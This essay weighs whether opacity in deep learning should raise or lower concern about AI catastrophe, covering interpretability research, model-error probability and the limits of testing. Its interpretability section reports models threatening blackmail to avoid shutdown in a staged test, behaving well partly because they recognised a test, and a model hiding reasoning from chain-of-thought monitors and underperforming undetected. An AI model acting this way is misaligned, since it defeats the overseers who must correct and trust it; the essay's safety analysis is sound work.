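# Whether ignorance of how deep learning works should raise or lower concern about AI risk

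## What is not understood about deep learning

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's prominent AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, image generators and software agents that write code. Developers set up a large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers and let an automatic procedure adjust them until the outputs are good, rather than writing the rules for producing answers themselves. The resulting system usually works, but often nobody can say in any detail why it gave one answer and not another. This is called opacity, meaning that people can observe a system's behaviour but cannot fully explain its internal causes.

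Some people cite how little is understood about deep learning as a reason to worry more about AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control caused by AI. Others reply that people who cannot explain today's systems are in no position to predict a disaster from future ones. It helps to know exactly what is not understood before assessing these arguments.

### Training and weights

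A neural network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. In a language model, the input represents text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. Many layers of simple units, called neurons, compute the output from the input. Roughly, each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes on a result, called its activation. A large model has billions of weights, which stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change.

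At the start the weights are random and the predictions worthless. Training improves them in small steps. The procedure feeds in a passage of text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty, the loss. For language models the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token: about 4.6 if that probability was 1 per cent, about 0.7 if it was 50 per cent. Calculus then yields, for each weight, the direction in which a slight change would lower the loss. With w for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size, the update is

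w ← w − η ∇L(w)

and the procedure, gradient descent, repeats it an enormous number of times. Afterwards developers train the model further, on examples of good answers and with rewards for the behaviour they want, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant.

No one decides what a particular weight should do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compared creating a model to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. He noted that developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the model's working parts then form by themselves. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, made the same point about a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

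Anyone who has a model's weights can read every one of them, and can find the output for any given input by running the model. But this only shows how the model behaves on that input, and there are far too many possible inputs to run. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 different prompts of just ten tokens. Predicting what a model will do on prompts that nobody has run requires an account of what groups of weights do together, and that account must be shorter than the weights themselves.

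In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that describing a language model in terms of weights and gradient descent explains it at the wrong level. They compare this to using quantum fields instead of gears to explain how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. The explanation would be true but useless to the person asking. They contrast language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said what each number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do.

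### Three kinds of ignorance

The claim that "we do not understand deep learning" can refer to at least three gaps in knowledge, each requiring different research to fill.

Ignorance of mechanism concerns a particular existing model. Understanding a model mechanistically means knowing which of its internal processes produce a behaviour, well enough to predict that behaviour in new conditions. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings, is some way from that standard. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting behaviour in novel situations as an open problem.

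Researchers do not fully understand how training produces generalisation. A model trained on a finite body of text can handle sentences that nobody has written before. Many settings of the weights would fit the training text about equally well but behave differently on other inputs, and no accepted theory predicts which of them gradient descent will reach. It is also unclear what sort of generalisation models end up with. Yonatan Belinkov (2025), in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, describes a "bag of heuristics", something between memorising and generalising. In his research, a few neurons control a model's arithmetic, yet models still make errors as basic as treating half a decade as 2.5 years.

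Researchers also do not know what later, more capable models will do. These models do not exist yet, and their designs, training and uses are undecided. Even a perfect account of a present model would only be evidence about them, though perhaps good evidence.

People can understand how a system works without being able to predict what it will do, and vice versa. Deep Blue's engineers fully understood how it worked, but could not have said beforehand what it would play on move 30 against Kasparov. If they could, they would have been strong enough to beat him themselves. The reverse was true of steam engines. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, points out in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) that for a long time people knew only that steam engines worked, and that thermodynamics came out of the later effort to learn how.

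Arguments about risk often infer one gap in understanding from another. Amodei writes that because researchers do not understand models' internal mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully predict misaligned behaviour (harmful actions that a system's creators did not intend) and so struggle to rule it out. This inference needs a further premise, that testing a model from the outside is not enough. He supports that premise for deception, since a deceptive system's outward behaviour misleads by definition, and questioning it is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. The premise is less obvious for other harms. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports a larger leap by researchers, who say that the chance of "apocalyptic malfunctions" will grow if models become more capable without becoming easier to interpret. Whether it grows depends on what the models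 are disposed to do, and the lack of an explanation does not settle that either way.

### How far interpretability has come

Claims to understand deep learning can also be used to reassure. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem and so ensured the integrity of open-source models. The firm based this claim about safety on a false claim about how well the models were understood. Yudkowsky and Soares collect the denials. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was untrue. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made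 the same claim to a US Senate forum, conceded under pressure that it was false. The programmer John Carmack, one of the signatories, called the statement clearly incorrect and said he had not proofread it.

Amodei recounts the partial successes researchers had achieved by the spring of 2025. In image models they had found single neurons that responded to recognisable things, such as a car detector that drew on wheel detectors. In language models, most neurons seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated words. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting them overlap. To separate the concepts, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the first network's activations as combinations of cleaner units called features. Anthropic found over 30 million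 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of Sonnet's features.

Researchers can also change what they find. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. Researchers can trace short chains of steps, called circuits. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin. By the end of 2024, the research lab Transluce had shown Yudkowsky how it corrected a model's error by changing its activations. A small open model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, kept answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce found that some of the strongest activations at the word "bigger" usually accompanied dates,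 the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, in all of which 9.11 does come after 9.9. When Transluce suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded, and remarked that the same fix in a five-line computer program would have been trivial.

Two estimates of how much progress interpretability still needs differ widely, and neither is based on a measurement. Amodei bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that the field was between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needed to be.

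In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, reported that a small set of internal patterns in Claude serves as a silent workspace, holding concepts that the model can use in its reasoning without writing them down. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds for each word in the vocabulary the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a test in which the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appears partway through the computation, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern helps produce the answer. When they deleted the workspace patterns,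 the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero.

One of their experiments bears directly on safety. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this scenario, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens picked up "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to recognising a test and ran the scenario again, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its original behaviour had therefore depended at least partly on recognising the test, which no transcript would have shown.

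The lens captures only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Anthropic does not know what determines which concepts enter this workspace. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited, Nanda reports that he reproduced the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses, but he does not expect it to flag everything important, and he expects many false positives.

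Two months later another means of inspection got worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text, the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026), describes a "substantial decrease". Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and includes incriminating information less often. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without being detected. OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety restrictions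 less often than Sol overall.

In October, Nick Cammarata (2026), a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that interpretability researchers had misread their field's founding evidence. A neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars had long been taken as proof that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a pointed V shape that the two share. He also re-examined GPT-2 XL, an old language model in which his 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted 1.7 per cent of the neurons. According to Hindustan Times, he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. For the newer Qwen3-32B, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) gives his preliminary figure as nearly 90 per cent of "neuron poles", which count a neuron's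 positive and negative activity separately.

The figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent belong to different models, and Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that the field did not make a like-for-like jump from one to the other. Nanda thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. The 90 and 0.01 per cent figures can both be fair, because labelling each neuron does not yet explain what the neurons do in combination. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might, when it fires together with one for socks, form part of a plan to take over the world.

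Follow-up work in November strengthened the narrower claim. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, find that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. "Predictable" here means that one can predict when a neuron fires, not what the whole model will do. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) added support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, finding that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn"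 hazardous knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which means an outside test could easily pass such a model as safe.

Researchers understand more about how deep learning works than they did in 2023, and their understanding has probably grown faster in 2026 than before. They still have a lot to learn before they can predict how models will behave in new conditions, which is the standard that matters for safety.

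### Whether the ignorance is overstated

Some critics think talk of black boxes was always exaggerated. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* grants that engineers cannot precisely control a model's output by editing its connections, but argues that this does not mean nobody knows how the systems work. It also objects to insiders using opacity to create a mystique, citing the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who asked Amodei why the universe is organised so that big blobs of computing power and enough data produce intelligence.

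This view has considerable merit. Developers know the architecture and the training algorithm exactly, because they wrote them. Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the amount of data and computing power used to train it, let them estimate roughly how well a large model will predict text before they train it. They can also measure behaviour without explaining it. For example, in an OpenAI simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. Amodei calls the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented" in the history of technology, which is hard to reconcile with Ball's example of steam engines. A footnote to Amodei's own essay lists economies, snowflakes and human brain development as things that people understand in principle but not in detail.

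However, scaling laws predict average loss over a large body of text. Two models with the same loss can behave differently in rare situations, because those situations barely affect the average. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* accepts that scaling analyses help on the large scale, but adds that developers cannot steer a model while it trains and can only start the run and examine the result. Behavioural tests describe behaviour under test conditions, and Sonnet 4.5's results in the blackmail scenario show that a perfect score may not hold when one internal condition changes.

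The critics are right that developers know something about how deep learning works, and right about average behaviour in familiar conditions. They can say much less about unfamiliar conditions, which are what arguments about catastrophe mostly concern. A trend line can suggest how capable the next model will be, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do with that capability.

### Two inferences, and two things to infer

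People draw opposite conclusions from the fact that deep learning is only partly understood. Some argue that builders who cannot explain a system cannot provide assurance, meaning justified confidence that it will not cause a stated harm, based on evidence others can check. When the harm could be extinction, they think this lack of assurance is itself a reason for more concern.

The opposing view is that a confident prediction of catastrophe needs detailed claims about what goals future systems will have and how training will produce them, and nobody understands either. Critics should therefore not promise doom, for the same reason that engineers cannot promise safety. Amodei says he can sympathise with people on either side, because opacity makes the dangers hard to rule out and solid evidence for them hard to find.

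The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different quantities. One is the probability of a catastrophe. The other is concern, meaning the weight the risk should get in decisions, which depends on the probability, the size of the harm and what anyone can do about it. If two equally large asteroids are equally likely to hit the Earth, but a spacecraft can deflect only the first, the money should go to deflecting the first. Someone whose estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe fell from 90 to 10 per cent after hearing the second argument would no longer confidently predict a catastrophe, but would still have ample reason to want safeguards.

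## How ignorance should change a probability

Someone who loses confidence in an argument about AI risk should move their estimate towards what they would believe without that argument. This usually lowers the probability of doom for someone who was convinced of doom and raises it for someone who was convinced of safety. Ignorance can therefore either raise or lower concern, and a short formula gives the size of the change.

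### The formula for model error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's writers may have made a mistake, so their figure is really the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that their argument is sound. Model error is the possibility that it is not. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound. The reader should then believe

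P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the report's own figure for the probability of catastrophe. P(A) is the probability the reader gives to the argument being sound, and P(not A) is the remaining probability that it has a serious flaw. P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. In simple cases it equals the prior, which is the probability the reader gave to catastrophe before hearing the argument.

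Suppose the reader puts the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw also at one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

It is generous to assume that only one in a thousand scientific arguments is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of their papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but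 left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Safety arguments about particle accelerators show why very low estimates are the most vulnerable to errors in the reasoning behind them. A key analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis needed around 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the bound. Tegmark and Bostrom did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The case for safety relied on the Earth having survived similar natural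 collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. When they corrected for this, they got a bound of one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. So an error in a safety argument does not by itself mean that the danger was greater than people thought.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told an Oxford audience the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10^-40. Someone who allowed a one in a trillion chance of a flaw in the physics, and a one in a trillion chance of disaster given the flaw, would estimate the probability at 10^-24, which is ten thousand trillion times Mangano's upper limit.

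For estimates as small as these, practically any fallback is higher, so doubt raises them. Mid-range estimates hardly change. The same allowance for error that doubles a risk of 0.001 per cent turns 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent. Ord and colleagues add that doubt likewise lowers very high estimates. A person who is 99.9999 per cent sure of catastrophe, but admits a one in a thousand chance of a flaw and has a fallback of 50 per cent, must raise their estimate of the chance of survival from one in a million to about one in two thousand. Their warning that doubt increases risk therefore applies to claims that a disaster is extremely unlikely. In AI, as Price notes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the probabilities people claim are very far from tiny.

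In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) defends the standard argument that a superintelligent AI would be beyond human control and could have any goal, including one whose pursuit would kill everyone. But he concedes that the argument would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and act on. He doubts that there are, but gives the possibility some probability, and this chance that the argument is wrong lowers the risk of catastrophe without bringing it to zero.

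His example also shows that the fallback probability depends on how an argument fails. If advanced AI turned out to be reliably moral, catastrophe would be unlikely, unless true morality called for replacing humans, a possibility Häggström considers. If researchers instead turned out to have misunderstood how training shapes goals, we would learn much less about what to expect.

### A pessimist and an optimist

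A pessimist has an argument that makes catastrophe 95 per cent likely, and an optimist has one that makes it 1 per cent likely. Each has 90 per cent confidence in their own argument and would put the probability at 20 per cent without it. The pessimist's estimate should then be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, which is 87.5 per cent, and the optimist's should be 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, which is 2.9 per cent. If both realise that they understand deep learning less well than they thought, and lower their confidence to 50 per cent, the pessimist's estimate falls to 57.5 per cent and the optimist's rises to 10.5 per cent. If their estimate without the arguments had been 0.1 per cent instead of 20 per cent, the same loss of confidence would have lowered both estimates.

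| Fallback | Trust in own argument | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | 87.5% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 57.5% | 10.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 85.5% | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 47.6% | 0.55% |

With t for trust, a for the argument's figure and f for the fallback, the formula becomes

P(X) = f + t(a − f)

Lowering t moves the estimate towards the fallback, f, so the estimate rises if f is above a and falls if f is below a. Ignorance could make even the pessimist more pessimistic, but only if the fallback were above 95 per cent.

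If the two share a fallback, growing ignorance moves their probabilities closer together. With a fallback of 20 per cent, the gap shrinks from 84.6 percentage points to 47, and it would close if they had no trust in their arguments. If their fallbacks differ, then the less they trust their arguments, the more their disagreement depends on those fallbacks. Much of the disagreement over whether ignorance about AI should reassure anyone, including the 2023 exchange between the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander, is about which fallback to use.

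The example leaves out two complications. A pessimist who says 95 per cent after allowing for possible mistakes has already applied the formula, and applying it again would count the same doubts twice. People also rarely rely on one argument. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black hole it made would decay at once, and also that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, natural ones would long ago have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. But arguments about AI catastrophe, on either side, often share assumptions about what training produces, so a single discovery could discredit several at once.

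### Where a fallback could come from

Ben Garfinkel writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that the prior matters a great deal for risks that are hard to analyse, because evidence and arguments can change people's estimates only so much. Some people who worry about AI ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. He thinks they are starting from a high probability, not far from 50 per cent, which evidence then has to lower. He starts from a low probability and wants arguments to raise it.

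He also suggests that people who study existential risks may rank AI so high partly because it is hard to analyse. Many risks sound alarming at first, when a probability of around 10 per cent might be reasonable, but closer study usually makes them look smaller. Climate researchers have models with some proven validity and a record of past temperature changes. People studying AI risk have to rely on loose analogies and abstract arguments, so their initial worry tends to remain.

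An estimate of risk should equal the average of the estimates that better understanding might produce, weighted by their probabilities, so people cannot relax just because better understanding would probably be reassuring. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it would lower an estimate of 10 per cent to 1 per cent. For the average to remain 10 per cent, the remaining cases must raise the estimate to 91 per cent, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10. Garfinkel therefore thinks a person can coherently expect the risk from AI to look small on closer study and still worry about it more than about other risks.

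The principle of indifference, the traditional way to get a probability from ignorance, gives equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to choose between them. If a prize is behind one of three doors, each door gets a sensible one third. For AI, the answer depends on how one divides the outcomes. Dividing them into catastrophe and no catastrophe gives catastrophe 50 per cent. But one could split "no catastrophe" into four futures, in which AI stalls well short of human ability, becomes powerful but remains a tool, becomes an independent agent under human control, or escapes control for a while before people recover it. Catastrophe is then one of five outcomes and gets 20 per cent. If one instead leaves "no catastrophe" whole and divides catastrophe into sudden extinction, slow extinction, a violent seizure of control and a gradual loss of it, four of the five outcomes are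 catastrophic, and the answer is 80 per cent.

For the optimist with trust of 0.5, a fallback of 20 per cent gives 10.5 per cent, one of 50 gives 25.5, and one of 80 gives 40.5, even though the optimist has learned nothing new about AI. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) quotes Terrence Fine's point that people who are truly ignorant about a set of alternatives are also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, and that the principle of indifference gives different answers for each.

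Treating all possibilities as equally likely also gives conflicting answers when the quantity is continuous. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Treating all side lengths as equally likely gives a 1/2 chance that a cube's side is half a foot or less. Those same cubes have faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, out of a possible one, so treating all face areas as equally likely gives a chance of 1/4. Doing the same with volume gives 1/8. Van Fraassen wrote that indifference here "disintegrated into paradox". The puzzle is one of a family named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand.

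Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, holds that there are exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox: separate the different problems that its wording conflates, or find something that makes the original problem well-posed. Neither helps much with AI, because identifying the right problem requires knowledge of how advanced AI will develop. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, points out that the faces of a die are equally likely for physical reasons, since people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. Nobody has similar grounds for treating a list of AI futures as equally likely.

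Defenders of the principle of indifference reply that assigning unequal probabilities would mean claiming knowledge that nobody has. That is a fair defence once everyone agrees on a list of outcomes, but it cannot justify the list. Anyone who argues that most possible AI goals are dangerous faces the same difficulty, because they too must decide what counts as one possibility.

A base rate is how often similar things have happened before, so it depends on what counts as similar. This is called the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man's chance of living to 80. He may belong to the classes of men, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surnames, and the survival rate presumably differs between them.

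Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the choice of comparison can matter for AI. After N trials without a failure, the rule gives a chance of 1/(N + 2) that the next trial fails. Someone who treats AI as the latest of a thousand inventions, none of which has ended humanity, gets about 0.1 per cent. Someone who compares it only with farming, the steam engine and nuclear weapons has three trials and gets 20 per cent. These are the two fallbacks in the table, and the choice between them determines whether ignorance raises or lowers the optimist's estimate.

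Neither class is very convincing. Most inventions cannot act on their own, so a thousand of them provide little evidence about one that might, and three trials are too few to support much of a conclusion. The survivorship problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found also applies, because any record of past technologies that people can consult will contain no human extinctions.

### Giving a range instead of a number

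If there is no good reason to choose 0.1 per cent over 20 per cent, it may be more honest to keep both. Imprecise probabilities represent a person's belief as a set of probabilities, often a range, instead of a single figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion consistent with the evidence. With trust of 0.5 and a fallback anywhere between 0.1 and 20 per cent, the optimist's probabilities range from 0.55 to 10.5 per cent and the pessimist's from 47.6 to 57.5 per cent.

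A range of probabilities can show how much evidence supports an estimate, which a single number leaves out. Someone who knows that a coin is fair, and has seen about half of a hundred tosses land heads, should put the chance of heads at 50 per cent. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias may also say 50 per cent, on far less evidence. Imprecise probabilities, which allow ranges, can assign exactly 50 per cent to the familiar coin and everything from 0 to 100 per cent to the unknown one. Those who prefer single numbers reply that the difference already appears in how people would revise their estimates. One more head would barely change the estimate for the familiar coin but would change the one for the unknown coin a good deal.

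Complete ignorance, a range from 0 to 100 per cent, has the serious drawback that no ordinary evidence can narrow it, which philosophers call belief inertia. Committee members at 0 and 100 stay there, and the others still fill the whole space between, however far they move. A slightly narrower range does respond to evidence. For example, evidence that is twenty times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not would turn a range of 1 to 99 per cent into one of about 17 to 99.95 per cent. But anyone who starts the range at 1 per cent needs a reason for leaving out everything below it, and so faces the problem of the fallback again.

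New information can even widen a range of probabilities. The philosopher Roger White imagines an observer who knows nothing about whether a claim is true, and so gives it a probability ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. Someone who knows the answer paints over both sides of a fair coin so that the observer cannot tell heads from tails. That person then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. Before the toss, the observer's probability for heads is 50 per cent. The coin then lands with the claim facing up. It has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so the observer's probability for heads now also ranges from 0 to 100 per cent. A finding about AI systems could have a similar effect if nobody knew whether it was a sign of danger or of safety.

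The main drawback of a range is that it may not settle a decision. Suppose a safeguard is worth paying for if the probability of catastrophe is above 2 per cent. The members of the optimist's committee give probabilities from 0.55 to 10.5 per cent, so some would pay for it and others would not. To decide, the optimist needs a further rule, such as going by the most worried member.

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, raised another difficulty in 2010. Take a coin of unknown bias and two bets. The first loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and the second does the reverse. The expected value of each bet could be anywhere between −10 and 15, so it seems permissible to refuse either. But anyone who accepts both is certain to gain 5, so refusing both looks irrational. Elga concluded that probabilities should be precise. Critics found decision rules for ranges that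 forbid refusing both bets, and he acknowledged this in a correction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers think a rule may permit refusing both, and object that the critics' rule has counterintuitive results in other problems.

One could instead average the range into a single number, but the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 0.1 and 20 per cent is about 10 per cent. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.4 per cent, too low to justify the safeguard. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that means are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and gives a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. A low typical value is worth knowing, but for someone who finds 0.1 and 20 per cent equally credible, the ordinary average is the right figure for working out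 an expected loss, because half of their belief is on 20 per cent.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue against basing policy on such figures, which they describe as speculation laundered through "pseudo-quantification". They have a point about false precision, since the optimist's 10.5 per cent is no more reliable than the 20 per cent that went into it. However, a government that ignores the figures still has to decide whether to require the safeguard. Price observes that the probabilities needed in risk management are often imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, and that people have to work with them whenever doing nothing is one of the options. If the safeguard is worth requiring only when the probability is above 2 per cent, a government that declines to require it is acting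 as if the probability were lower than that.

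## Why opacity may mean that no one can assure safety

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors also work with probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely. They usually ask whoever built the system for assurance that it is safe. Some people who worry about AI argue that nobody can provide this assurance for a powerful deep learning system. They can argue this without claiming that a catastrophe is likely.

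1. Assurance that a complex system will not cause a catastrophe can come from analysing its design, from testing it, or from a record of use in which people correct faults as they appear.
2. Nobody understands deep learning systems well enough to assure their safety by analysing their design.
3. Without that understanding, tests and past use support conclusions only about conditions similar to those in which people tested and used the system.
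4. AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will operate in conditions that differ in important ways from those of any earlier test or use.
5. So nobody can now assure that such systems will not cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion follows from the four premises. Few people dispute the premise about design, since interpretability still has a long way to go. Most objections are that testing, or a record of use, can assure safety without interpretability.

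### What analysing a design adds

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how anyone could be justifiably confident in a critical computer system before it had been in use for a long time. Engineers have well-tested theories of how bridges and machines will behave. They can also build in extra strength, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five.

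Software has no such margin. A program can handle thousands of inputs correctly and fail on one that looks just like them. Language models have the same weakness. A test showing that a model compares most decimals correctly would not have revealed that it ranks 9.11 above 9.9.

Programmers can sometimes prove that a program has a certain property, such as never getting stuck waiting for itself. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. The difficulty is greater for AI catastrophe, because nobody has a formal description of "does not cause a catastrophe".

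They were considering programs that people had written and could read line by line. Even so, they concluded that nobody could demonstrate the reliability that some aircraft systems require, a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. So opacity is not the only obstacle to assurance, but it makes assurance harder by removing evidence that testing cannot easily replace.

### How much testing can show

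Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p needs enough clean trials that a system failing at that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3 and, when p is small, the bottom is about −p. The number of trials needed is therefore

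n ≈ 3/p

It takes about 300 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred, and about three million to rule out one in a million. If one trial fails, the numbers needed rise to about 470 and 4.7 million.

The amount of testing required quickly becomes impractical when a single failure is unacceptable. To be 95 per cent confident that a system has less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, a tester needs about 300 years of operation without one. A developer could run 300 copies for one year instead. But if people are going to run a million copies, the chance that any of them causes a catastrophe in a year has to be below 1 per cent, and the test needs 300 million copy-years.

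The same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did this kind of calculation for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that should fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. On average, testers would wait about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, to see such a system fail once. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

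Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer should believe. Take someone who starts out completely ignorant of a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for a further t hours without one is then

t₀/(t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours, must be almost that confident before the test begins. Very high confidence must therefore come mostly from something other than testing. Engineers get it for a bridge from physics and from experience with similar bridges. Nobody has the mechanistic understanding that could provide it for a deep learning system.

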